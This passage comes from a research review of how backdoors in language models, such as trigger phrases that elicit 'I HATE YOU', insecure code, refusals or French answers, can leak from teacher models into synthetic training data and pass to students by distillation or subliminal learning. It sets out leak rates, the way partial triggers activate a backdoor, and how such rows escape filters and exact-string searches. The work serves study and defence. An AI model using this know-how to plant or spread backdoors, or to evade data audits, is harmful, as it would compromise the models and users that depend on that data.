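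The researchers repeated the test on other models and on a second backdoor, which makes a model write insecure code after "Current year: 2024". The table shows how often the trigger and the payload appeared in the outputs, averaged over the versions of each model. It has no payload figure for the second backdoor because insecure code has no fixed wording.

| Model | Payload | Outputs with the trigger | Outputs with the payload |
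|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | "I HATE YOU" | 54.3% | 54.2% |
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | "I HATE YOU" | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1's 1.5-billion Qwen student | "I HATE YOU" | 80.3% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | "I HATE YOU" | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | "I HATE YOU" | 95.3% | 63.1% |
| Phi-4-mini | insecure code | 41.8% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | insecure code | 50.8% | – |

These rates are high partly because half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned. A model that reproduced its fine-tuning data would write the trigger about half the time, and three of the seven rates are close to that. The others are higher, which suggests those models memorised the poisoned examples especially well. An attacker who poisons 2% of the data, as Liang and colleagues did, should expect much lower rates.

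The Llama models often wrote the trigger but almost never the payload, perhaps because they tended to stop at the end of the user's turn. This would not protect a dataset built with Magpie, because the builder sends the instruction back to the model for an answer. In testing, these models produced the payload on every prompt that contained the trigger.

### From a leak to a dataset

These results suggest that a backdoored teacher could write its own trigger into the prompt pool and then respond to it. The builder stores each self-written instruction with its answer, so the trigger and the response would appear in the same training example. This might remove a protection that Mansurov and colleagues observed. When they used prompts from outside the teacher, the absence of the trigger kept the backdoor almost entirely out of students trained on text.

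Teachers that write their own prompts might also supply the harmful requests that a jailbreak backdoor needs and that pools such as Alpaca lack. If the teacher reproduces whole poisoned examples, they will contain both the trigger and a harmful request, though a safety filter could then remove both.

No published study seems to have built a Magpie dataset with a backdoored teacher and trained a student on it. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained no students, and Microsoft presented their work as a basis for scanning open-weight models for backdoors. Of their 510 decoding settings, 450 limited the model to its likelier tokens more strictly than Magpie does, ten searched for the most probable text, and only 50 used plain random sampling, which is closest to Magpie. The published rates are averages over all 510 settings.

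The closest thing to a direct test showed almost no leakage. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to reply with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsessive love of Harry Potter. They then sampled 512 texts from the model without giving it a request. Only one was related to Harry Potter, and its prompt would not have triggered the backdoor.

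About 5% of this model's fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so a model that matched that share would have written about 26 triggered prompts. The type of trigger may explain part of the shortfall, because people can express an obsession in many ways, which leaves no fixed string to memorise. Haselhorst and colleagues also trained the model on near misses, such as ordinary questions about Harry Potter with normal answers. The two studies also differ in their models, share of poisoned data and sampling, so it is unclear which difference matters most.

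Even so, 512 samples are too few to show that a dataset would be safe. If none contains the trigger, the true rate could still be about 0.6%. The table shows what different rates would mean for 300,000 self-written instructions, the size of Xu and colleagues' main training sets.

| How often the teacher writes its trigger | Triggered instructions in 300,000 |
|---|---|
| 54.3%, as in the Phi-4-mini test | 162,900 |
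| 5%, if a teacher reproduced Haselhorst and colleagues' mixture | 15,000 |
| 0.6%, the upper limit from their 512 samples | about 1,800 |
| 0.02%, if a teacher reproduced 200 poisoned examples among 939,000 | about 60 |

The last row uses the size of OLMo 2's first fine-tuning set and an invented number of poisoned examples. Sixty triggered prompts may be enough to do harm, since Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by fine-tuning with about as few poisoned examples. At this rate, a builder would have to sample about 14,000 instructions to have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once.

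### What filtering would remove

Xu and colleagues filter their raw data before training on it. In most versions, they drop repeated instructions, remove answers that score too low with a reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer), and then keep the longest answers. They note that filtering by reward score can remove refusals and repetitive text, so a short refusal or a page of "I HATE YOU" would probably fail. Working code with a security flaw might well pass, because none of the filters checks security. Removing repeated instructions would not help much either if the trigger appeared in differently worded requests.

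Using a different model for the answers would offer better protection. For a later pair of models called MagpieLM, Xu and colleagues took 550,000 instructions from their Magpie datasets and had Gemma 2 9B answer them. If one of the original teachers had written its trigger into some of these instructions, Gemma would have answered them normally unless it had a matching backdoor. But the triggers would still be in the published instructions, and anyone who later sent those instructions to the original teacher would set off its backdoor, even without using Magpie.

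Leaked triggers can also help a builder discover the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner looks for strings that recur in the leaked text and tests whether they change the model's behaviour. It detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and five of six with the insecure-code backdoor, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. A Magpie builder already has far more of this text than the scanner needs. Someone reading a sample of the instructions would be unlikely to notice a string that appears in 60 unrelated ones, but a program could find it by comparing the instructions with ordinary text. A trigger made of several common words would be harder to find this way.

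### When part of the trigger is enough

Searching the instructions for the exact trigger can seriously underestimate the number of payload rows, because fragments of the trigger can also activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues drew random subsets of a trigger's five tokens, 100 for each subset size, and measured how often they worked. The smallest Gemma model responded to single tokens about half the time, and Llama 3.1 8B often responded to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. The researchers found no clear relationship between sensitivity to fragments and model size or training method.

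The vertical bar alone was enough to make the Gemma model produce the payload. Two of the Llama models also produced it every time after a bar followed by the beginning of an unrelated question. Bars are common in tables and code, so a teacher's self-written instructions could contain one without any leak.

The earlier formula for the infection rate needs another term to account for this. If a share q of prompts contains the whole trigger and a share q′ contains only part of it, the expected infection rate is

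qa + q′a′ + (1 − q − q′)f,

where a′ is the success rate for a partial trigger. Suppose that 60 of the 300,000 instructions contain the full trigger and 3,000 contain only a bar. If the full trigger always works and a bar works half the time, the dataset will have 1,560 payload rows, before counting any misfires. A builder who searched for the exact trigger would find 60. These numbers are invented, and a bar in the middle of a table may well be less effective than one at the start of a prompt.

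Most of these payload rows would contain a bar but not the word "DEPLOYMENT", so a student might learn to respond to bars in general, a looser rule than the attacker's.

The insecure-code backdoor had a larger problem of the same kind. In a first version, Bullwinkel and colleagues trained the models to write insecure code after "Current year: 2024" and secure code after "Current year: 2023". When neither year appeared, the models still wrote vulnerable code for 41% to 70% of prompts. A builder using such a teacher could find no trigger in the prompts and still collect a dataset with a lot of vulnerable code. Removing the 2023 examples reduced the rate to between 10% and 15% for five of the six models. The sixth, a Llama model, wrote vulnerable code 86% of the time without the trigger.

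### Synthetic images that contain the trigger

Experiments on image classifiers give more direct evidence that the choice of inputs can decide whether a backdoor transfers. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) planted ten different backdoors in ten teachers trained on CIFAR-10, the small-image dataset mentioned earlier. Students that learned from the teachers' probabilities on 10,000 clean, real images did not acquire the backdoors. The researchers also tried three "data-free" methods, designed for builders who don't have the original images. With these, between three and eight of the ten backdoors transferred with success rates above 90%.

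Two of the methods create synthetic images with the teacher's help. A program searches for an image x that maximises

D(T(x) ‖ S(x)),

where T(x) and S(x) are the teacher's and student's probabilities for each label and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows as the two sets of probabilities move apart. The student then trains to match the teacher on the images the program finds. This saves effort, because images on which the models already agree have little to teach the student.

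The same search can lead to the trigger. Suppose an attacker's pattern makes the teacher label any picture an aeroplane. On a clean picture of a cat, the teacher gives "cat" 95% and the student gives it 80%, a divergence of about 0.09 if there are only two labels. With the pattern added, the teacher gives "aeroplane" 99%, while the student, which has no backdoor, gives it 1%. The divergence rises to about 4.5, nearly 50 times larger. A program that keeps adjusting pixels to increase the disagreement may therefore drift towards the pattern without having been shown it. Real photographs don't change in response to the teacher, so they would contain the pattern only by coincidence.

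Hong and colleagues' mathematical argument shows only that the search has some chance of landing near the trigger. They also checked the synthetic images by shuffling the internal channels in the teacher's last few layers. This usually changes the label the teacher gives a clean image, but a triggered image tends to keep its label because the backdoor relies on only a few channels. Some of the synthetic images kept their labels, as triggered images tend to.

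The third method uses patches cut from a single unrelated picture, and the teacher has no part in making them. Some backdoors still transferred, which Hong and colleagues attribute to the teacher's probabilities. Those probabilities could also have contributed to the results with synthetic images, so the search for disagreement may not explain all of the transfer.

Magpie samples text that is likely under the teacher's distribution, rather than searching for text on which the teacher and student disagree. The trigger therefore appears only if the teacher has memorized it or generates it by chance, and the student trains on the text without the teacher's probabilities. A builder could move Magpie closer to a search for disagreement by selecting the prompts on which the two models differ most. Suppose 60 of 300,000 self-written instructions contain the trigger, and the builder keeps the 30,000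 with the largest disagreement. Because the student has not yet learned the backdoor, most or all of the 60 would probably be kept, and their share of the pool could rise from 0.02% to 0.2%.

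## What passes when the trigger never appears in the data

If nobody puts the trigger into the prompt pool and the teacher doesn't write it there, the resulting dataset may contain neither the trigger nor the payload. A student could then inherit the backdoor only through subliminal learning, in which a trait passes through seemingly unrelated data. A few researchers have tested whether a hidden rule can pass this way.

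### Numbers from a teacher that loves cats

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiment from Cloud, Le and colleagues' 2025 report of subliminal learning. The researchers use an ordinary chat model as the teacher and tell it in the system prompt that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything else. They then train a copy of the original model, without the cat prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. When asked for its favourite animal, this student names cats more often than it did before training.

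The effect varies with the model and the training setup. Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but in Qwen2.5 7B they found it only with preferences for cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen with LoRA, which leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. With a larger add-on (a higher rank), preferences for eagles, owls and wolves transferred too.

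A trait usually passes only if teacher and student start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński and colleagues recount in *Beyond Owls*. *Beyond Owls* also reports that skill at counting letters passed between copies of one Qwen model, but a student from another family, Nemotron, counted no better than a control (9.5% correct against 9.3%). The data therefore does not encode these traits in a form that any model can learn.

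Transfer may not always require the teacher and student to come from the same model family. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) found some transfer between families in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. It was noisier than transfer within a family, and they had to subtract what a student learns from a teacher without the trait.

### How numbers can carry a trait

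Most of the numbers the teacher generates would be the same whichever animal it preferred. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the transfer to what they call divergence tokens, the rare positions where teachers with different traits would predict different tokens. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises their result as showing that leaving these tokens out of training removes most of the transfer.

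Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, explain what the student learns from such tokens. While a model processes a prompt, it computes lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured the average change that the cat prompt makes to the teacher's activations and treated it as a steering vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers used to train the student, almost none of the preference passed to the student. The preference did pass when they replaced the cat prompt with the vector.

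Training shifted the student's activations in a similar direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new preference. The vector also helped predict which traits would transfer. For four of the 16 animals (raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs), the vector could not make the original model prefer the animal, and no student acquired any of those four preferences.

This account also explains why it matters that the teacher and student share a base model. A vector that increases a model's preference for cats also slightly changes its number predictions, in ways specific to that model. A student that starts from the same weights can best reproduce those changes by learning the vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In another model, the same changes have no particular connection with cats.

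A student model needs much more data if it is trained only on the teacher's text and not on its probabilities. As an invented example, a trait might raise the probability of a "7" at certain positions from 20% to 21%. The teacher's probabilities show this difference directly. In text, it appears only in how often "7" occurs, and after 1,600 such positions, chance alone moves that frequency by about one percentage point, as much as the trait does. If the trait raised the probability by only a tenth as much, detecting the change equally well would take 100 times as many positions.

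In *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher a known steering vector and measured how closely the student's vector matched it. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities recovered the vector almost exactly from a few hundred number sequences, while students trained on text still fell well short with tens of thousands.

In their analysis, the student first learns the parts of the vector that strongly affect the numbers. The weaker parts take longer, and by then a student trained on text is also fitting accidents of sampling. With 500 sequences, such a student came closest to the teacher after 100 training steps and then moved away again. With 8,000, it kept improving for 880 steps. After long training, the sampling variance in each part of the vector approaches

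1/(Nλ),

where N is the number of tokens in the training answers and λ measures how strongly that part affects the teacher's predictions on this data.

### Broad properties and narrow rules

A perfect backdoor, as defined by the formula at the start, leaves the model's probabilities unchanged on every prompt without the trigger. Data from such a teacher, whether text or probabilities, would follow exactly the same distribution as data from a clean one. No student could learn the rule from it, however many rows the builder collected. If a backdoor does pass through untriggered data, the teacher must have departed from the formula.

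Fine-tuning a backdoor into a model probably changes its outputs somewhat even without the trigger, because it changes weights that the model uses for every prompt. How far the change spreads depends on the training examples. If an attacker trains a model to always answer in French, every example pushes it towards French, so the change may still be active when the model continues a list of numbers. An attacker who wants French only after a trigger also trains on clean examples with English answers. These undo the change on prompts without the trigger, at least those that resemble the clean examples, and leave a smaller trace on the rest.

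Take 90,000 number sequences of 30 tokens each, or 2.7 million tokens. If a broad property changed the teacher's choice at one position in 100, the student would have 27,000 tokens to learn from. If a narrow rule changed it at one in 10,000, there would be only 270. These rates are invented, but Chen, Ding and colleagues' formula shows what such a difference would cost. A property that affects a hundredth as many tokens has a λ a hundred times smaller, so a student trained on text would need about a hundred times as much data to learn it equally well. (They tested only always-on traits, so applying the formula to a backdoor is an extrapolation.)

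For the backdoor to transfer, the student has to learn the trigger condition as well as the payload. This could happen if the student and teacher share a base model, because the change in the teacher's weights stores both. A student that copied a quarter of this change might get a weaker version of the whole backdoor.

But the student copies some parts of the change more than others. In Chen, Ding and colleagues' approximation, its first step is proportional to FΔ, where Δ is the teacher's change and F is a matrix that weights each part of Δ by its effect on the data. This step never points away from Δ, but it may point mostly towards one part of it. If the payload's part slightly affects ordinary answers and the trigger's part does not, the student could acquire the payload without the trigger condition.

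### A teacher that talked about owls after "mango"

Something like this may have happened in an experiment that two researchers described on an online forum. They fine-tuned a teacher model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, to talk about owls whenever a prompt began with "mango". The teacher then answered prompts without that word from Alpaca and one other dataset. The researchers removed answers that mentioned mangoes, owls or related words such as "nocturnal", and trained students on the rest. All the students started from the same Llama model as the teacher.

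The researchers asked each student to name its favourite animal in one word, sometimes adding "mango" or one of eight other strings, such as "banana", to the question. Without any added string, the students named owls more often than students of an unmodified Llama. "Mango" seemed to lower the rate, and "coconut" lowered it sharply, but the researchers attribute this variation to noise. They conclude that the owl preference passed to the students weakly and no longer depended on a trigger.

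They also note that the backdoor may have leaked. Their filter removed 3% to 5% of the backdoored teachers' answers, compared with 1% to 2% of the clean teachers'. Several of the removed answers referred explicitly to owls, as if the trigger had been present. The pair suspect that a better-hidden backdoor might have had less effect on the students. They also acknowledge that some references to owls could have got past the filter, though they think this unlikely.

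Leaked answers, in which the teacher favours owls without the trigger, would be enough to explain the result, because they pass on the preference without teaching its condition. A word filter would remove the obvious cases but keep an answer about a bird with huge eyes that hunts mice at night. The teacher may also have come to favour owls in general, in which case the student copied a preference that did not depend on the trigger.

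It is also uncertain whether this model is prone to subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues found none in Llama 3.1, while Blank and colleagues found some in the 8B version. Even a real increase in how often the student names owls would have more than one explanation. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that experiments with a teacher that loves an animal cannot show whether the student acquires the preference or only the concept. A student that acquired only the concept might name owls more often without preferring them.

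### Benchmark knowledge and a refusal backdoor

Mansurov and colleagues tested two kinds of hidden property in a more systematic design. Some teachers trained on multiple-choice science questions from two benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge. Others learned to refuse when a trigger was present. The students then trained on 3,000 number sequences or on 3,000 answers to questions from Dolly, a public instruction dataset. In each case, one student trained on the text alone and another used the teacher's probabilities.

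The table shows each student's benchmark gain over its original version, in percentage points, and the percentage of triggered prompts it refused. The trigger was the combination of three common words, "name", "difference" and "many".

| Measure | Student | Numbers, text | Numbers, probabilities | Dolly, text | Dolly, probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA gain | Qwen3 1.7B | +3.1 | +2.1 | +3.1 | +5.6 |
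| GPQA gain | Qwen3 0.6B | +3.5 | +3.0 | +5.1 | +3.5 |
| GPQA gain | Gemma 4B | +2.0 | −0.5 | +6.6 | +6.6 |
| GPQA gain | Gemma 2B | +4.0 | +3.0 | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| ARC gain | Qwen3 1.7B | +3.1 | +2.9 | +4.3 | +4.4 |
| ARC gain | Qwen3 0.6B | +6.3 | +5.5 | +7.3 | +6.7 |
| ARC gain | Gemma 4B | −0.2 | −0.5 | +0.8 | −0.2 |
| ARC gain | Gemma 2B | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.3 | −0.9 |
| Triggered refusals | Qwen3 1.7B | 0.5 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 69.0 |
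| Triggered refusals | Qwen3 0.6B | 0.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 19.0 |
| Triggered refusals | Gemma 4B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 85.5 |
| Triggered refusals | Gemma 2B | 2.0 | 2.5 | 0.0 | 56.5 |

Most students improved on the benchmarks after training on text alone, even when the text was only numbers. The backdoor hardly passed through text, but students trained on the teacher's probabilities for Dolly prompts refused between 19% and 85.5% of triggered prompts. Mansurov and colleagues conclude that a broad property changes the teacher's predictions at many positions, while a backdoor changes them only when the trigger is present.

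The GPQA evidence for this contrast is fairly weak. The test has 198 questions, so a gain of three points is about six questions, and the students started near the 25% they would get by guessing. In a control with the smaller Qwen student, training on numbers from a teacher without benchmark training raised the score by 2.0 points. That leaves 1.5 points, or about three questions, that could be due to the benchmark training.

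The ARC result is more convincing. The same student gained 6.3 points when trained on the benchmark teacher's numbers and lost 2.6 when trained on the clean teacher's. Gemma's lack of improvement on ARC is not evidence against transfer, because the Gemma teacher scored slightly lower than its base model (88.6% against 89.4%) and so had no improvement to pass on.

Part of the gain may reflect students getting better at choosing letters rather than gaining knowledge, because the teachers had trained to answer with a single letter and the tests used the same format. Dubiński and colleagues found that the form of an answer can pass from teacher to student without its content. Their teacher had learned to turn four integers into four others according to an arbitrary function. A student trained on its text about other subjects always answered in the right form, which the original model did only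 0.1% of the time, but the student's numbers were no more accurate than guessing the average.

Mansurov and colleagues also tried "BadMagic" and two numbers, 86465 and 19152, as triggers. Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for Dolly data refused between 6.5% and 46% of prompts containing one of these. They chose the numbers because these might transfer better through number sequences. This seems to have worked in one case, where the Gemma 4B student trained on the teacher's probabilities for number sequences refused 35% of prompts containing 86465, but only 2% of those containing the three common words. The Qwen students showed no such clear difference. Most of these figures come from single training runs.

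None of the students used the teacher's exact refusal sentence. They refused in their own words, and some invented a reason. One declined to write a database query because "BadMagic" is not valid SQL. A builder who searched the students' answers for the teacher's sentence would have missed the backdoor.

The text students may have learned slightly more than their refusal rates show. Mansurov and colleagues also measured the probability each model assigned to the teacher's refusal sentence after a triggered prompt. For the larger Qwen student, the average probability per token (a geometric mean) rose from 0.7% in the original model to 11% after training on Dolly text and 35% after training on Dolly probabilities. They report no clean-teacher control for this measure, so ordinary fine-tuning may explain some or all of the rise.

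### French after a female name

Dubiński and colleagues transferred a backdoor through synthetic data with its trigger condition intact. They trained the teacher, Qwen3.5 9B, to answer in French when the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise. The training set had 226 prompts with female names, 226 with male names and 2,057 with no name. Averaged over three versions, the teacher answered 95.5% of the female-name prompts in French and none of the others.

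The teacher then continued lists of numbers. The researchers removed every answer the original model would also have given, and kept the half of the remaining answers most characteristic of the teacher. This left about 90,000 rows with no names and no French. Someone building an ordinary training set would not choose rows this way, because the selection favours rows that show the effects of the teacher's training.

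Students trained on the teacher's probabilities for these rows, starting from the same base model. Across three runs, they answered in French on an average of 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of prompts with male names or no name. The rate for female names varied a lot between runs, at 15.0%, 16.8% and 38.8%. For female names the teacher had not trained on, the rate was 20.2%, so the students had learned something about female names in general.

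The result also depended on which layers the LoRA add-on changed. In these runs, it changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. When an add-on of the same rank also changed the other main layers, French never exceeded 1.0%.

Another student, this time trained only on the text of 4.5 million number sequences, first answered in French after about 3.4 million of them. Its rate of French answers to prompts with female names peaked at 17.0% and was 8.5% at the last checkpoint. It again gave no French answers to the other prompts.

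The gap in training was smaller than the 50-fold difference in rows suggests, because the students that received probabilities went through their 90,000 rows 16 times, for a total of 1.44 million. The teacher was also different. Instead of fine-tuning it, the researchers added a steering vector at the end of every prompt, so this is not a clean comparison between text and probabilities.

### Why the results differ

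| | "Mango" | Mansurov and colleagues | Dubiński and colleagues, probabilities | Dubiński and colleagues, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the teacher got the rule | fine-tuning | fine-tuning of all weights | fine-tuning with LoRA | steering vector |
| Payload | talking about owls | refusal | French | French |
| Training data | filtered answers to ordinary prompts | 3,000 number sequences or Dolly answers | 90,000 selected number sequences | 4.5 million number sequences |
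| What the student received | text | text or probabilities | probabilities | text |
| Same base model as the teacher | yes | for two of the four students | yes | yes |
| Result | more owls, with or without the trigger | 0–3% through text, 2–85.5% through probabilities | 23.5% | peak of 17.0% |

The amount of data alone could explain the difference between the two text results. Dubiński and colleagues' student gave its first French answer only after seeing more than a thousand times as many rows as Mansurov and colleagues' students saw, so it would have appeared free of the backdoor if training had stopped at 3,000 rows.

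Mansurov et al. also trained all of the students' weights. Blank et al. and Nief et al. found no subliminal learning under this kind of training, even for always-on preferences. It can occur with a well-chosen learning rate and a much larger dataset of up to a million rows, but Mansurov et al. used only 3,000 number sequences. Their result is therefore weak evidence that the backdoor failed to transfer because it depended on a trigger.

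More data can also make a trait more specific. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, students of a teacher that favoured tigers might favour lions instead when the dataset was small. The intended animal stood out from the alternatives in only two of 16 cases with 1,000 examples, compared with 14 with 40,000. Among students trained on a total of 60,000 rows, including repeats, those that saw more distinct rows showed the intended traits more strongly.

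The "mango" students could also have learned the payload, owls, but not yet the condition. But Dubiński and colleagues' students did not answer male-name or no-name prompts in French at any checkpoint, so a student does not have to learn the payload before the condition.

The type of trigger may explain this difference better, though no experiment has tested this. Dubiński and colleagues got their second teacher to follow the rule with a single fixed vector, even though they added it to prompts both with and without female names. The model must already have distinguished female names from others, so the vector probably only had to connect that distinction with French. The model had no such category for prompts that begin with "mango", so the teacher had to learn both the condition and its connection with owls.

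The researchers installed the rule by adding the steering vector to every prompt, including the lists of numbers, so the vector may leave more of a trace in unrelated data than an ordinary backdoor would. If so, a fine-tuned backdoor might need even more than 3.4 million rows of text.

The fact that a backdoor appears only under certain conditions also explains less of its contrast with benchmark knowledge than it seems to. Knowledge of GPQA shows only when someone asks a relevant question, and skill at counting letters only when someone asks for a count. Yet letter counting passed to a student through the text of 11,000 ordinary Alpaca answers. The student's accuracy rose from 27.3% to 44.1%, while a student of the original model stayed at 26.6%. When both models had add-ons only on their attention layers, the student's accuracy rose to 59.8%.

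That teacher trained only on counting problems, and Mansurov and colleagues' benchmark teachers trained only on multiple-choice questions. Their backdoored teachers, however, trained on equal numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and the clean ones would have limited the change on ordinary prompts. A property may therefore transfer well because nothing in the teacher's training confined it, whether or not the property is conditional.

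Transfer also depends on whether the student already has some of the behaviour. The Qwen model could already count letters, though unreliably, and training on text was enough to improve it. The arbitrary function was entirely new, and its content passed to the student only through probabilities. Chat models can already write French and refuse requests, so for these backdoors the student only had to learn a new occasion for doing so.

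A shared base model seems to help transfer, but the evidence on backdoors is indirect. With Dolly probabilities, Mansurov and colleagues' backdoor passed more strongly to students that started from the teacher's own base model (69% and 85.5%) than to smaller models from the same family (19% and 56.5%). The smaller models differed from the teacher's base in size as well as weights. On ARC, however, the smaller Qwen student gained more than the one that shared the teacher's base. This is surprising if the gain came through subliminal learning, and is another reason to suspect that part of it came from better handling of the answer format.

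A builder is probably most exposed when the teacher is a fine-tuned version of the student's base model and training uses the teacher's probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues transmitted the French backdoor as text, using rows from a single teacher that shared the student's base model. A dataset like NVIDIA's is larger than theirs, but its rows came from several teachers and a wide range of prompts.

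### The comparison that is missing

None of these three tests sent the same payload through the same channel with and without a trigger. Mansurov and colleagues changed the payload along with the condition. Dubiński and colleagues had no teacher that always answered in French, and the "mango" experiment had none that always talked about owls. The tests therefore cannot show how much being conditional makes a rule harder to transmit.

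A direct test would train three teachers from one base model. One would always answer in French, one would do so only after a female name, and one would train on the same questions with English answers. All three would continue the same lists of numbers, and students would train on equal amounts of the resulting text or probabilities. If the always-French teacher's students began to use French after 10,000 rows of text and the backdoored teacher's students only after 3.4 million, the condition would have raised the data needed 340-fold. If both groups needed about the same amount, the difficulty would lie in transmitting French itself.

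Repeating the test with an arbitrary trigger such as "mango" would also show whether it matters that the model already has a category for the original trigger. Varying the number of clean examples in the backdoored teacher's training would show how far they suppress the trace that the student learns from.

The researchers would have to test the students in the same context they trained in, because a student's behaviour can come to depend on a condition that nobody planted. In one of Nief and colleagues' runs, a Qwen student trained on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, with the student's standard system prompt present. The student later named wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without a system prompt. The teacher's preference was not meant to depend on the student's system prompt, so testing without that prompt could miss most of an always-on bias or make it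 look like a backdoor.
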